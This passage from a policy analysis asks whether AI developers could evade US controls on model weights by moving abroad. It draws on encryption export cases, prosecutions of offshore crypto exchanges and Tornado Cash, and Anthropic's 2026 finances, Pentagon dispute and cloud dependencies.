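On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would abandon most of the controls. Under the new rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Developers of open-source encryption could post their code online if they notified the government. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations.

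The industry's best argument against the controls was that foreign companies could supply encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues' survey findings went before Congress in June 1999, and George Washington University later said that the survey had "arguably" led to changes in the controls. On the day deregulation was announced, Sun's chief executive complained in Sun Microsystems' *Sun Welcomes Deregulation of Encryption Exports* (1999) that foreign companies were generally free to export stronger products. The clearest case of foreign pressure came in June 2000, when the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States adopted a similar policy in July.

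However, foreign products had been on sale for years before the government changed its policy, and in 1996 the president had ordered officials to disregard those products. The political risk had grown by 1999, when all five House committees with jurisdiction had approved versions of SAFE, a bill to loosen the controls. Diffie and Landau think the administration acted to keep control of the policy. Their account overstates how united Congress was, because the armed services and intelligence committees had made the bill much more restrictive (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

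Vice President Gore, who made the announcement, was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. An official recalls in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Gore had praised a plan in 1993 for federal agencies to hold copies of people's encryption keys. Diffie and Landau say the government was also under pressure because open-source software had no single manufacturer it could control, and because the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. The government had also lost a case in a federal appeals court in May 1999.

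These pressures came together within a few months, so no one can measure how much each contributed. Foreign supply probably mattered mainly because American companies, which had influence in Congress and with Gore, could complain about losing sales to it. There were few offshore projects, and one of the largest had stalled.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program online without applying for a licence. He sued the government, arguing that the export rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials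 had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. The government changed its rules, and the case ended without a rehearing or a final decision on them, so the 1999 opinion is not binding precedent anywhere. The opinion covered only source code, and the panel gave no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a machine runs.

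*Junger v. Daley* has more authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The district court ruled against him because it considered the programs mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed the decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that courts must consider what code does when they judge a regulation. It did not strike down any control, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules.

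### Whether weights are speech

These cases would give some support to a developer challenging a ban on publishing weights. Researchers study published weights, alter them and share the results, much as programmers do with source code. The Sixth Circuit counted Junger's programs as speech even though they also did practical work on a computer. If officials could refuse permission to publish for almost any reason, the developer could make the same prior-restraint argument that persuaded the panel in Bernstein.

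There are also good arguments for upholding controls on weights. People write source code, and others can read it to learn how a program works. Training sets weights automatically, and even specialists can learn little by reading them, so weights are closer to object code in this respect. The government would probably repeat its 1996 argument that it controlled encryption software for what the software could do on a computer, not for the ideas it contained. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, it could uphold a narrow restriction, particularly if the government had good evidence that a model would help people carry out serious attacks.

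The argument also depends on whether the developer intends to publish. Diffie and Landau describe a convention under which documents with very limited circulation get little First Amendment protection. An aircraft's maintenance manual is a book, but the law treats it more like a part of the aircraft. An American company sending closed weights to its subsidiary in Dublin would have trouble claiming that it was speaking to the public. The speech argument is therefore most useful to an open-weight developer, who could publish at home if it succeeded and would not need to relocate.

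### From encryption to weights

Each of the 1990s arrangements has a rough counterpart for AI models.

| Case | What happened abroad | Counterpart for weights | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Publication | A foreign partner posts weights trained in America | Sending the file is an export, and printing it is impractical |
| C2Net | A foreign firm rebuilt the product | A foreign firm trains its own version | It must pay for another training run |
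| Sun | A foreign partner built on published work | An American company sells a partner's model | The government can put pressure on the American company |
| RSA | A subsidiary hired local experts | An American company funds a foreign laboratory | The laboratory needs chips and expertise from outside America |
| OpenBSD | Foreigners wrote the code from the start | A foreign group trains and publishes a model | It must pay for the whole project |

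Encryption software was much easier to develop abroad than a frontier AI model is. The mathematics was public, and two people in Brisbane, Young and Hudson, wrote a program good enough for both C2Net and RSA. A frontier model needs a large training run, and developers keep many of their methods secret. A foreign team would therefore need more American help than Young and Hudson did, and a rule against technical assistance would hinder it more. Some limits on such assistance exist today.

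An offshore developer could also escape the export controls and still sell to Americans. Data Fellows, a Finnish company, advertised that customers could use its encryption in the United States as well as abroad. An offshore AI developer could lose the American market, because several of the proposed laws cover deployment in the United States.

A well-made 128-bit encryption product from Finland was as hard to break as one from California, whereas a foreign AI model may remain behind the best American one for years. That lag would not stop a group that only wanted to publish its model.

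The leaks of the 1990s did limited damage because the government mainly wanted to keep most of the world's messages easy to intercept. Diffie and Landau say the controls achieved this for about forty years. A determined user in Oslo could download PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and the large American companies complied with the controls. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights, by contrast, could fail after a single leak.

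## Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges and US enforcement

In the 1990s a foreign company could lawfully sell strong encryption to Americans, because the United States restricted exports of encryption but not its use at home. By contrast, American law required a cryptocurrency exchange that served Americans to register and to verify its customers' identities. Two of the largest exchanges, BitMEX and Binance, served Americans from abroad without doing either. Both avoided punishment for more than five years, then pleaded guilty in American courts.

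### How American law reaches a service abroad

To punish a company abroad, a government needs a law that covers what the company does, and it needs to get hold of a person or an asset.

In finance, whether a country's law applies to a company depends largely on where its customers are. Binance had to follow US law regardless of where it was registered, because serving American customers made it a US financial institution, as Garland explained in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* when the company pleaded guilty.

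US authorities have leverage over foreign companies through their payments, suppliers and people. Most international dollar transfers pass through American banks, which can freeze them and must answer subpoenas. A foreign company may also rent servers from an American provider or employ Americans. Its founders may have a house in Massachusetts or want to be able to visit the United States.

### BitMEX

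BitMEX let customers bet up to 100 times their deposit on the price of bitcoin. Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed opened it for trading in November 2014 through a company registered in the Seychelles. On 1 October 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued them, and federal prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020) alleged that the company had never had an employee in the Seychelles and that about half its workforce was in the United States. The company stored data with Amazon, used Google for email, and had applied for an American trademark on its name. At least 85,000 accounts with some American connection had deposited bitcoin worth more than $11 billion.

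Hayes had told investors in 2015 that the Seychelles did not require a licence from exchanges that did all their business offshore, and that dealing only in bitcoin would help shield BitMEX from regulation. But BitMEX still had to pay American salaries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*, the company lied to a bank about a subsidiary so that it could move millions of dollars through the US financial system.

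BitMEX made only weak efforts to keep Americans out. Customers needed only an email address to open an account, and they could hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). The CFTC alleged that BitMEX had paid commission to at least 1,100 American customers for bringing in other traders, and that Delo had changed one prominent American user's recorded location to Canada.

The Seychelles gave the founders little protection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged With Violation* alleged that Hayes bragged that bribing officials there cost just "a coconut". But when the CFTC (2020) announced its lawsuit, it thanked the Seychelles financial regulator for its help.

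Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts on the morning of the announcement. Hayes and Delo were abroad but surrendered the following spring. All three pleaded guilty in 2022 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial firms to guard against money laundering. They agreed to forfeit $10 million each and received probation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025). The company agreed to a $100 million civil penalty in August 2021, and a judge imposed a $100 million criminal fine in January 2025.

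BitMEX is a weak test of what a company can achieve by going offshore, because so much of it stayed in the United States. Binance moved much further out of the reach of US authorities.

### Binance

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian, founded Binance in August 2017. The company moved between countries and for years declined to name a headquarters, so no single government could easily claim to be its regulator. Binance still wanted American business, and US Attorney General Merrick Garland said Zhao told senior managers that the American market represented 20% to 30% of potential revenue.

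In June 2019, Binance announced that it would block Americans from its main site and open a separate, registered exchange for them. It blocked some, but kept some of its most valuable American traders on the main site and encouraged them to hide where they were. More than a year later, an internal report listed 16% of registered users under "United States". In the next monthly report, Binance changed that label to "UNKWN".

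The CFTC (2023) sued Binance, Zhao and the company's former chief compliance officer in March 2023. On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, failing to register as a money transmitter, and violating the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The last charge concerned trades between American users and people in sanctioned countries, including nearly $900 million with users in Iran. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and to accept an outside monitor. Zhao pleaded guilty to a Bank Secrecy Act charge, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison.

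Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to enter his plea in person. He presumably thought a settlement was better for him and the company than years as a fugitive running a business that banks would be afraid to deal with. Someone with no business to protect would have had less reason to go.

Binance continued to operate as a foreign company after the settlement, but it had to accept American supervision.

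### FTX and extradition

FTX opened in 2019 and moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. It collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars in customer deposits for his trading firm, investments and political donations.

Bahamian police arrested FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States on 12 December 2022. He agreed to extradition and was in New York nine days later. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

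FTX officially kept Americans off its main exchange and served them through a separate company, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with stealing, not with avoiding registration. The case is therefore little evidence of whether an offshore exchange could keep American customers. It shows how quickly a small country may extradite a businessman whose company it had welcomed a year earlier.

A developer that published weights from the Bahamas might be harder to extradite than Bankman-Fried was. Extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. Fraud meets that requirement, but a country that had attracted a developer by allowing it to publish weights would be unlikely to make publishing them a crime. The Bahamas also held the United States to the terms of Bankman-Fried's extradition. In July 2023 US prosecutors dropped a campaign finance charge against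 him because the Bahamian government said it had not agreed to extradite him for that offence.

### Pardons and changes in enforcement

On 27 March 2025 President Trump pardoned the three BitMEX founders and Gregory Dwyer, an early employee whom prosecutors had charged alongside them. Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says* reported that the company that owned the exchange was also pardoned. Trump pardoned Zhao that October.

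In April 2025 the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team and told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges for their users' actions or for regulatory violations the exchanges had not knowingly committed. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its own lawsuit against Binance in May. Congress had not repealed the laws that BitMEX and Binance broke, but the industry had supported Trump's campaign and the new administration wanted cryptocurrency business in the United States.

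It would be risky for a developer to publish weights in defiance of a control and wait for a friendlier president. The exchange founders received their pardons only after years of litigation and, in Zhao's case, prison. The administration that pardoned them also issued the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, so its leniency towards cryptocurrency founders was weak evidence that it would be lenient towards AI developers.

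### Years of operation before enforcement

| Service | Opened | First major US action | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | November 2014 | Civil and criminal charges, October 2020 | Nearly 6 years |
| Binance | August 2017 | CFTC lawsuit, March 2023 | About 5½ years |
| FTX | 2019 | Founder's arrest for fraud, December 2022 | About 3½ years |
| Tornado Cash | 2019 | Sanctions, August 2022 | About 3 years |

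Mondaq's *CFTC Charges Crypto Derivatives Platform with Trading and AML Violations*, a commentary by lawyers at the time, said that the charges against BitMEX made no new law and were remarkable, if at all, for how large the exchange had grown and how long it had run before anyone acted. BitMEX had earned more than $1 billion in fees by then, and its two penalties came to $200 million, less than a fifth of that. Zhao seems to have made the same calculation at Binance, where he wrote in a 2019 chat that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

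Late enforcement against an exchange still did some good because the exchange was still operating. Binance had to start reporting suspicious transactions and review its old ones, which gave investigators evidence about past crimes. A late case against a publisher of weights could punish the people responsible, but the model would stay in circulation. Five years is also far longer than the year or two other developers have typically needed to reproduce a new result, so the restricted capability would probably be common before the trial.

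The government would probably move faster against a frontier model than it did against the exchanges. BitMEX and Binance hid their American customers, and regulators spent years working out how old financial laws applied to a new industry, whereas a developer that publishes weights usually announces it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released its models. Even three days is too slow once anyone can download the file, so punishment can protect a ban on publication only by deterring developers beforehand. A founder who expects a delay of several years and then a possible pardon will not be much deterred. A government that took the danger seriously would therefore prefer to block the departure or the release in advance.

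### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a closer parallel to published weights than any exchange, because its main programs kept working after their developers gave up control of them. It is a mixer, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a pool and keeps a secret code. The user later withdraws the same amount to a new address, using the code to prove that the withdrawal matches one of the deposits without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or delete the main ones.

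The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder money from a $600 million theft. The order made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash's smart contracts, but could not shut them down. GitHub, the American site that hosted the source code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts, but other people reposted copies. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still read, copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it.

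Six users challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court held that IEEPA did not let the government block the unchangeable contracts because they were not property. It reasoned that nobody could own them, control them or stop anyone else from using them. It said Congress would have to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

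A developer could make a similar argument about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but the analogy would be imperfect. Many open-weight models come with a licence in which the developer claims rights over the file, and a copy on a company's server clearly belongs to somebody. The ruling also did not protect the people who had written the code. It concerned sanctions, and would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against a developer before publication.

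### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors charged Tornado Cash developers Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Storm lived in Washington state, where agents arrested him. Semenov was abroad, and the FBI was still looking for him when Storm's trial ended two years later, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer found guilty on 1 count in partial verdict* (2025). A third developer, Alexey Pertsev, lived in the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed.

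On 6 August 2025, a New York jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Two weeks later, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. In March 2026, the department nevertheless asked to retry him on both undecided charges in October.

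Storm's lawyers had meanwhile asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on every count. At a hearing in April 2026 she reserved her decision and discussed dates for a retrial at the end of the year. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, the defence said he had maintained a lawful tool that ordinary people used, and that convicting him would make it a crime to publish decentralised software, in breach of the First Amendment. Prosecutors said he had helped money launderers and profited from them.

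The two sides also argued about whether New York was the right place for the trial. Prosecutors pointed to investors there and to a cloud service, used by Tornado Cash, that had an account at a Manhattan bank. Storm lived in the United States, so the dispute was only about which American court could hear the case, but it shows that prosecutors will rely on slight connections.

The jury convicted Storm of an offence that has no equivalent for weights, since publishing a model does not transmit money. The evidence is more instructive, because the prosecution relied not only on the publication of code but also on his continuing work on the service, his profits, and signs that the team knew criminals were using it. Protos' *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts* mentions T-shirts showing a washing machine beside the slogan "I keep my Ether clean with tornado.cash".

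### Selling access and giving weights away

A developer that moved abroad and sold access to its model would be in much the same position as Binance, because having American customers would make it subject to American law. It could remove most of the legal risk by sincerely blocking those customers, but it would lose the revenue from its home market. A half-hearted block like Binance's would create evidence of intent.

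A developer that gives its weights away needs no customers or payments and can release them with one upload. Congress could still pass a law covering the upload, on the ground that Americans can download the file, but the authorities would have no subscriptions to cut off and perhaps nobody within reach to arrest.

Such a developer could still face American enforcement. Sending the weights from Texas to the foreign host is an export, so the offence is complete before publication. Founders who are American citizens, or who have homes and families in the United States, are easy to find, as Reed was. Prosecutors can also demand records from an American investor, bank or cloud provider, and the government can order an American site to take the file down.

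Selling services around a free model would bring back the legal exposure that free publication avoids. Developers of open-weight models often pay for the next model by selling a hosted version, technical support or custom training, and any of these could give them American customers and dollar income. Staying involved could also be risky, because a developer that kept issuing updates, or helped users remove safeguards after learning that criminals were using the model, would look more like Storm than one that posted the file and stopped. Lying to a bank or deleting records, as BitMEX allegedly did, can be a separate offence.

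A group of foreigners could avoid all this by training a model outside the United States without American money, posting it from a country that allowed publication and selling nothing afterwards. The United States could still put them on a sanctions list, charge them in their absence and press their host country to act against them. They would probably have to live as Semenov does, keeping away from any country that might arrest them. Three or four committed people might accept that, but a company with thousands of employees could not.

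## Investors, cloud partners and government contracts

A frontier developer that left the United States in defiance of the government would risk its business as well as its founders' freedom to travel. American frontier developers raise much of their money from American investors, rent computers from American cloud companies and sell mainly to American customers. The finances Anthropic published in October 2026 give a rough measure of these ties, and suggest that a developer could take much of its capital elsewhere but would struggle to replace American customers and computing. Federal contracts matter much less, at least as a source of income.

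### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon among the private buyers. All six sell chips or computing power, so Anthropic would need their goodwill if it tried to rebuild abroad.

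Investors' money does little to keep Anthropic from relocating. Shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't ask the company for a refund. At the end of June, Anthropic still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The November sales would have brought its holdings to nearly $240 billion, before fees and spending since June.

Anthropic could move its headquarters abroad and keep its listing on Nasdaq, a New York exchange that lists many foreign companies. Outside shareholders would have trouble stopping the move, because a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust elects most of the directors, so the founders would probably need the board's support too. Google and Amazon receive non-voting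 shares, so they would have to exert pressure through their contracts.

Leaving could still make the founders and staff much poorer. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Many employees also hold shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for the company to recruit and raise more money. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. A developer that large would need to merge with one of the world's largest foreign companies to escape American tax residence.

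### Computing commitments and American customers

Anthropic has committed to buy far more computing than its savings can cover. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These three commitments alone total about $269 billion.

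Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they count different things. Hindustan Times cites $417 billion for commitments made since the end of 2025. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The highest figure, from a later version of the prospectus, is $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases. About half is due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

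By the highest count, Anthropic needs about $450 billion by the end of 2030, roughly twice the cash it would have had after listing. New investors, lenders or customers must provide the rest. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and by the end of October sales were running at $81 billion a year.

Most of those customers are American. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's brief report on the prospectus, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the share was the same in the first half of 2026, American customers paid about $10.9 billion and foreign customers about $5.4 billion.

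Revenue gives a rough way to compare staying in the United States with leaving. Suppose the government permanently barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, as the June directive briefly did for two models. If Anthropic stayed and could check nationality reliably, it would lose about a third of its revenue, plus whatever foreign nationals inside the United States spend. If it left and lost the American market, it would lose about two-thirds. Leaving would be better only if it could keep many of its American customers, or if the order forced it to switch off its models for everyone, as happened in June.

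A foreign company can lawfully sell to Americans, so Anthropic would not automatically lose all that revenue. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in early 2026 that a company buying computing years ahead could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by one year. A move that interrupted sales for a year could have the same effect, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

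### OpenAI's funding and its promises to two states

OpenAI is still private and may list its shares in 2027, so it depends more than Anthropic on its next round of private investment. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year.

AI developers can raise foreign capital without relocating. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank, a Japanese technology group that is one of its largest backers, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund. Foreign money has so far helped OpenAI grow without moving its headquarters.

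OpenAI also has a legal tie that Anthropic lacks, because it began as a charity. Its restructuring in October 2025 could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, did not object. These officials can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI agreed that its non-profit foundation would keep the power to appoint the commercial company's directors, and that a safety committee of the foundation could halt the release of a model. It also agreed to give notice of major governance changes and committed to remain in California.

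A developer can usually pay its investors to accept a move, but it can't win over a state attorney general that way, because attorneys general answer to voters. If OpenAI announced a move to Canada, California could accuse it of breaking the terms on which the state had let it restructure. Those terms would not stop OpenAI from opening foreign offices or renting data centres abroad, and they would do little to prevent a single release of weights abroad. California could also agree to change them.

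### How the cloud partnerships work

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have several roles in Anthropic's business. In this kind of arrangement, a cloud company buys shares in the developer, and the developer promises to spend much larger sums renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company may also supply chips it designed. It sells the developer's models to its own customers and passes on the revenue after taking a fee.

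Money that a cloud company invests in an AI developer can return to it as payment for computing. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The two investments together would cover at most half of that purchase.

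| Partner | Invested | Further investment offered | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | $110 billion |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion, tied to performance targets | $114.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025 | None reported here | $44.9 billion |

The Amazon and Google figures come from Hindustan Times. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, for the same total of $33 billion.

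An investor can also fund a developer with computing credits, which, unlike cash, can be spent only on that investor's cloud. Microsoft reportedly provided much of its early funding for OpenAI this way. A developer that relocated would be unable to use its remaining credits unless the same cloud company kept serving it.

Developers also depend on cloud companies for custom chips. Amazon designs Trainium chips, and Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers mostly rent these from the company that designed them and have to adapt their software to each type. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* (2026) describes an agreement for Google and Broadcom to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Anthropic can switch more easily than most developers because it also trains on Nvidia and AMD chips. But all four kinds come from American companies, and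 chip licensing would limit what Anthropic could buy abroad.

Lenders also finance some of the chips Anthropic uses. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees the debt. Two such deals raised $35 billion and $63 billion. Because Anthropic doesn't own these chips, it could not simply move them to another country.

Resale may be the hardest part to replace quickly. The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Many marketplace customers already have an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account and can add Claude to the same bill. Anthropic could sell to them directly and save the fees it pays its partners, but some would probably choose another model from the same marketplace.

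The effect of a move on these agreements would depend mostly on the US government's attitude. The table gives likely outcomes, though these would also depend on the wording of each contract.

| Term | If the government tolerated the move | If it ordered American partners to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Money already invested | The developer keeps it | The developer keeps what it can get out of reach |
| Further investment | Depends on the conditions attached | Ends |
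| Minimum payments | Still due | Probably a matter for the courts |
| Rented computing | Could continue, though American controls would still cover weights stored in the United States | Ends |
| Custom chips | Available through the same clouds | The developer must adapt its software to other chips |
| Resale | Could continue, since the clouds already sell some foreign models | Ends |

Most of the terms could therefore survive a friendly departure, but a developer that kept them would fail Redwood Research's test of independence.

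Either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale is British, so Anthropic can already rent from a foreign supplier, but that supplier still depends on Nvidia, an American chipmaker.

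### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US government began over the terms of a defence contract. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It would not allow the government to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop these limits and accept "all lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic refused.

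On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. One applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not make Anthropic such a risk, and set aside the designation made under that statute. The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The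 court issued a permanent injunction forbidding the government to enforce the designation.

The other statute covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advised contractors to treat the designation as binding.

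Anthropic lost little direct income. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, just after the designation. Demand for its coding tools may have hidden some losses, but the company clearly did not need a defence contract to stay in business.

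The designation could do Anthropic more damage by driving away private customers. A defence contractor may use Claude in an accounting program and not know whether that counts as government work. National Law Review suggests that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. The prospectus warns investors that the government's view of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners.

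Anthropic's IPO filing lists other ways the government could hurt its business. Restrictions like those of June 2026 could return, officials could take visa action against the company's employees, and export controls on chips "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Such export controls would make it harder to move computing abroad, even for a company that wanted to leave because of the other risks.

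Moving abroad would not have solved Anthropic's problem with the Pentagon. The government could still refuse to buy from the company and tell its contractors to do the same, and might find it easier to call a foreign supplier a security risk. Anthropic could also lose some constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, although Anthropic's American subsidiary would keep its own.

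### Britain's offer

The British government took the dispute as an opportunity to propose that Anthropic expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as New York. Neither step would have taken the company out of American control. A second listing lets investors trade the shares on another exchange, but it doesn't change where the company is incorporated or where it keeps its weights. The offer is better understood as a way for Anthropic to reduce its dependence on the United States, as Leicht recommended to other democracies.

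Anthropic went on hiring in London but did not take up the second listing. Its prospectus names only Nasdaq, although the company also offered shares to the public in Britain. The amount it wanted to raise probably had much to do with this. All the new listings in London raised only about £2 billion in 2025, and Anthropic wanted about forty times as much. British investors could also buy the shares in New York without a London listing.

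Anthropic had strong reasons to look abroad in 2026 but still chose an American listing. It fought the government in court and negotiated over the June directive, and Amodei had dinner with Trump a few weeks before the prospectus came out. This supports the view that home ties are strong, but the timing weakens the evidence somewhat. By December 2025, before the Pentagon dispute became public, Anthropic had already hired lawyers to prepare for a listing. It was therefore continuing with an existing plan, which is easier than choosing the United States afresh. The June directive was also too short-lived to show whether Anthropic would have listed at home under a lasting ban on foreign users.

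### Why the ties might be weaker than they look

Foreign governments could replace some of the capital. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, both state investment funds, have already invested in Anthropic. A government that wanted its own frontier developer might accept losses that a private investor would not. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, and only a few state funds each own that much. A state fund could more easily pay for one training run, or for a smaller company that gave up serving customers on Anthropic's scale.

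Government business can also become a reason to leave. The Pentagon tried to use a contract to change how Anthropic restricted its models, then used the designation to stop other companies using them in defence work. A developer might decide that large government contracts expose it to too much pressure. Foreign customers could reach a similar conclusion about American suppliers, as Langdock's customers did. If they insisted on a supplier whose service Washington could not cut off, the third of revenue that comes from abroad would become a reason to move. For now it is more a reason to open data centres and subsidiaries in those countries, which Anthropic could do without giving up its American customers.

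A developer that gives its weights away needs no customers, so it doesn't have to rent computing capacity for millions of users or sign decade-long contracts. If a foreign state paid for its training run, the developer could give up most of the ties described here.

Meta and Nvidia both publish model weights, and both would put large American businesses at risk by moving abroad. Small developers have less to lose, but they would need a state or a wealthy donor to pay for a frontier model.

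### Evidence that would help settle the question

Anthropic's listing will make some of these ties easier to measure, because researchers can now compare its daily share price with those of other AI companies when the government announces a new restriction. A large fall would show that investors expect staying under American rules to be expensive. Their reaction to a credible report that Anthropic planned to leave would show whether they thought leaving or staying was worse.

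Contract terms would be more direct evidence. Listed American companies must file their most important contracts but can withhold some details. An agreement would tie Anthropic strongly to the United States if it let Amazon cancel when Anthropic moved its headquarters, but much more weakly if it let Anthropic shift its spending to Amazon's data centres in other countries, at least until the government intervened.

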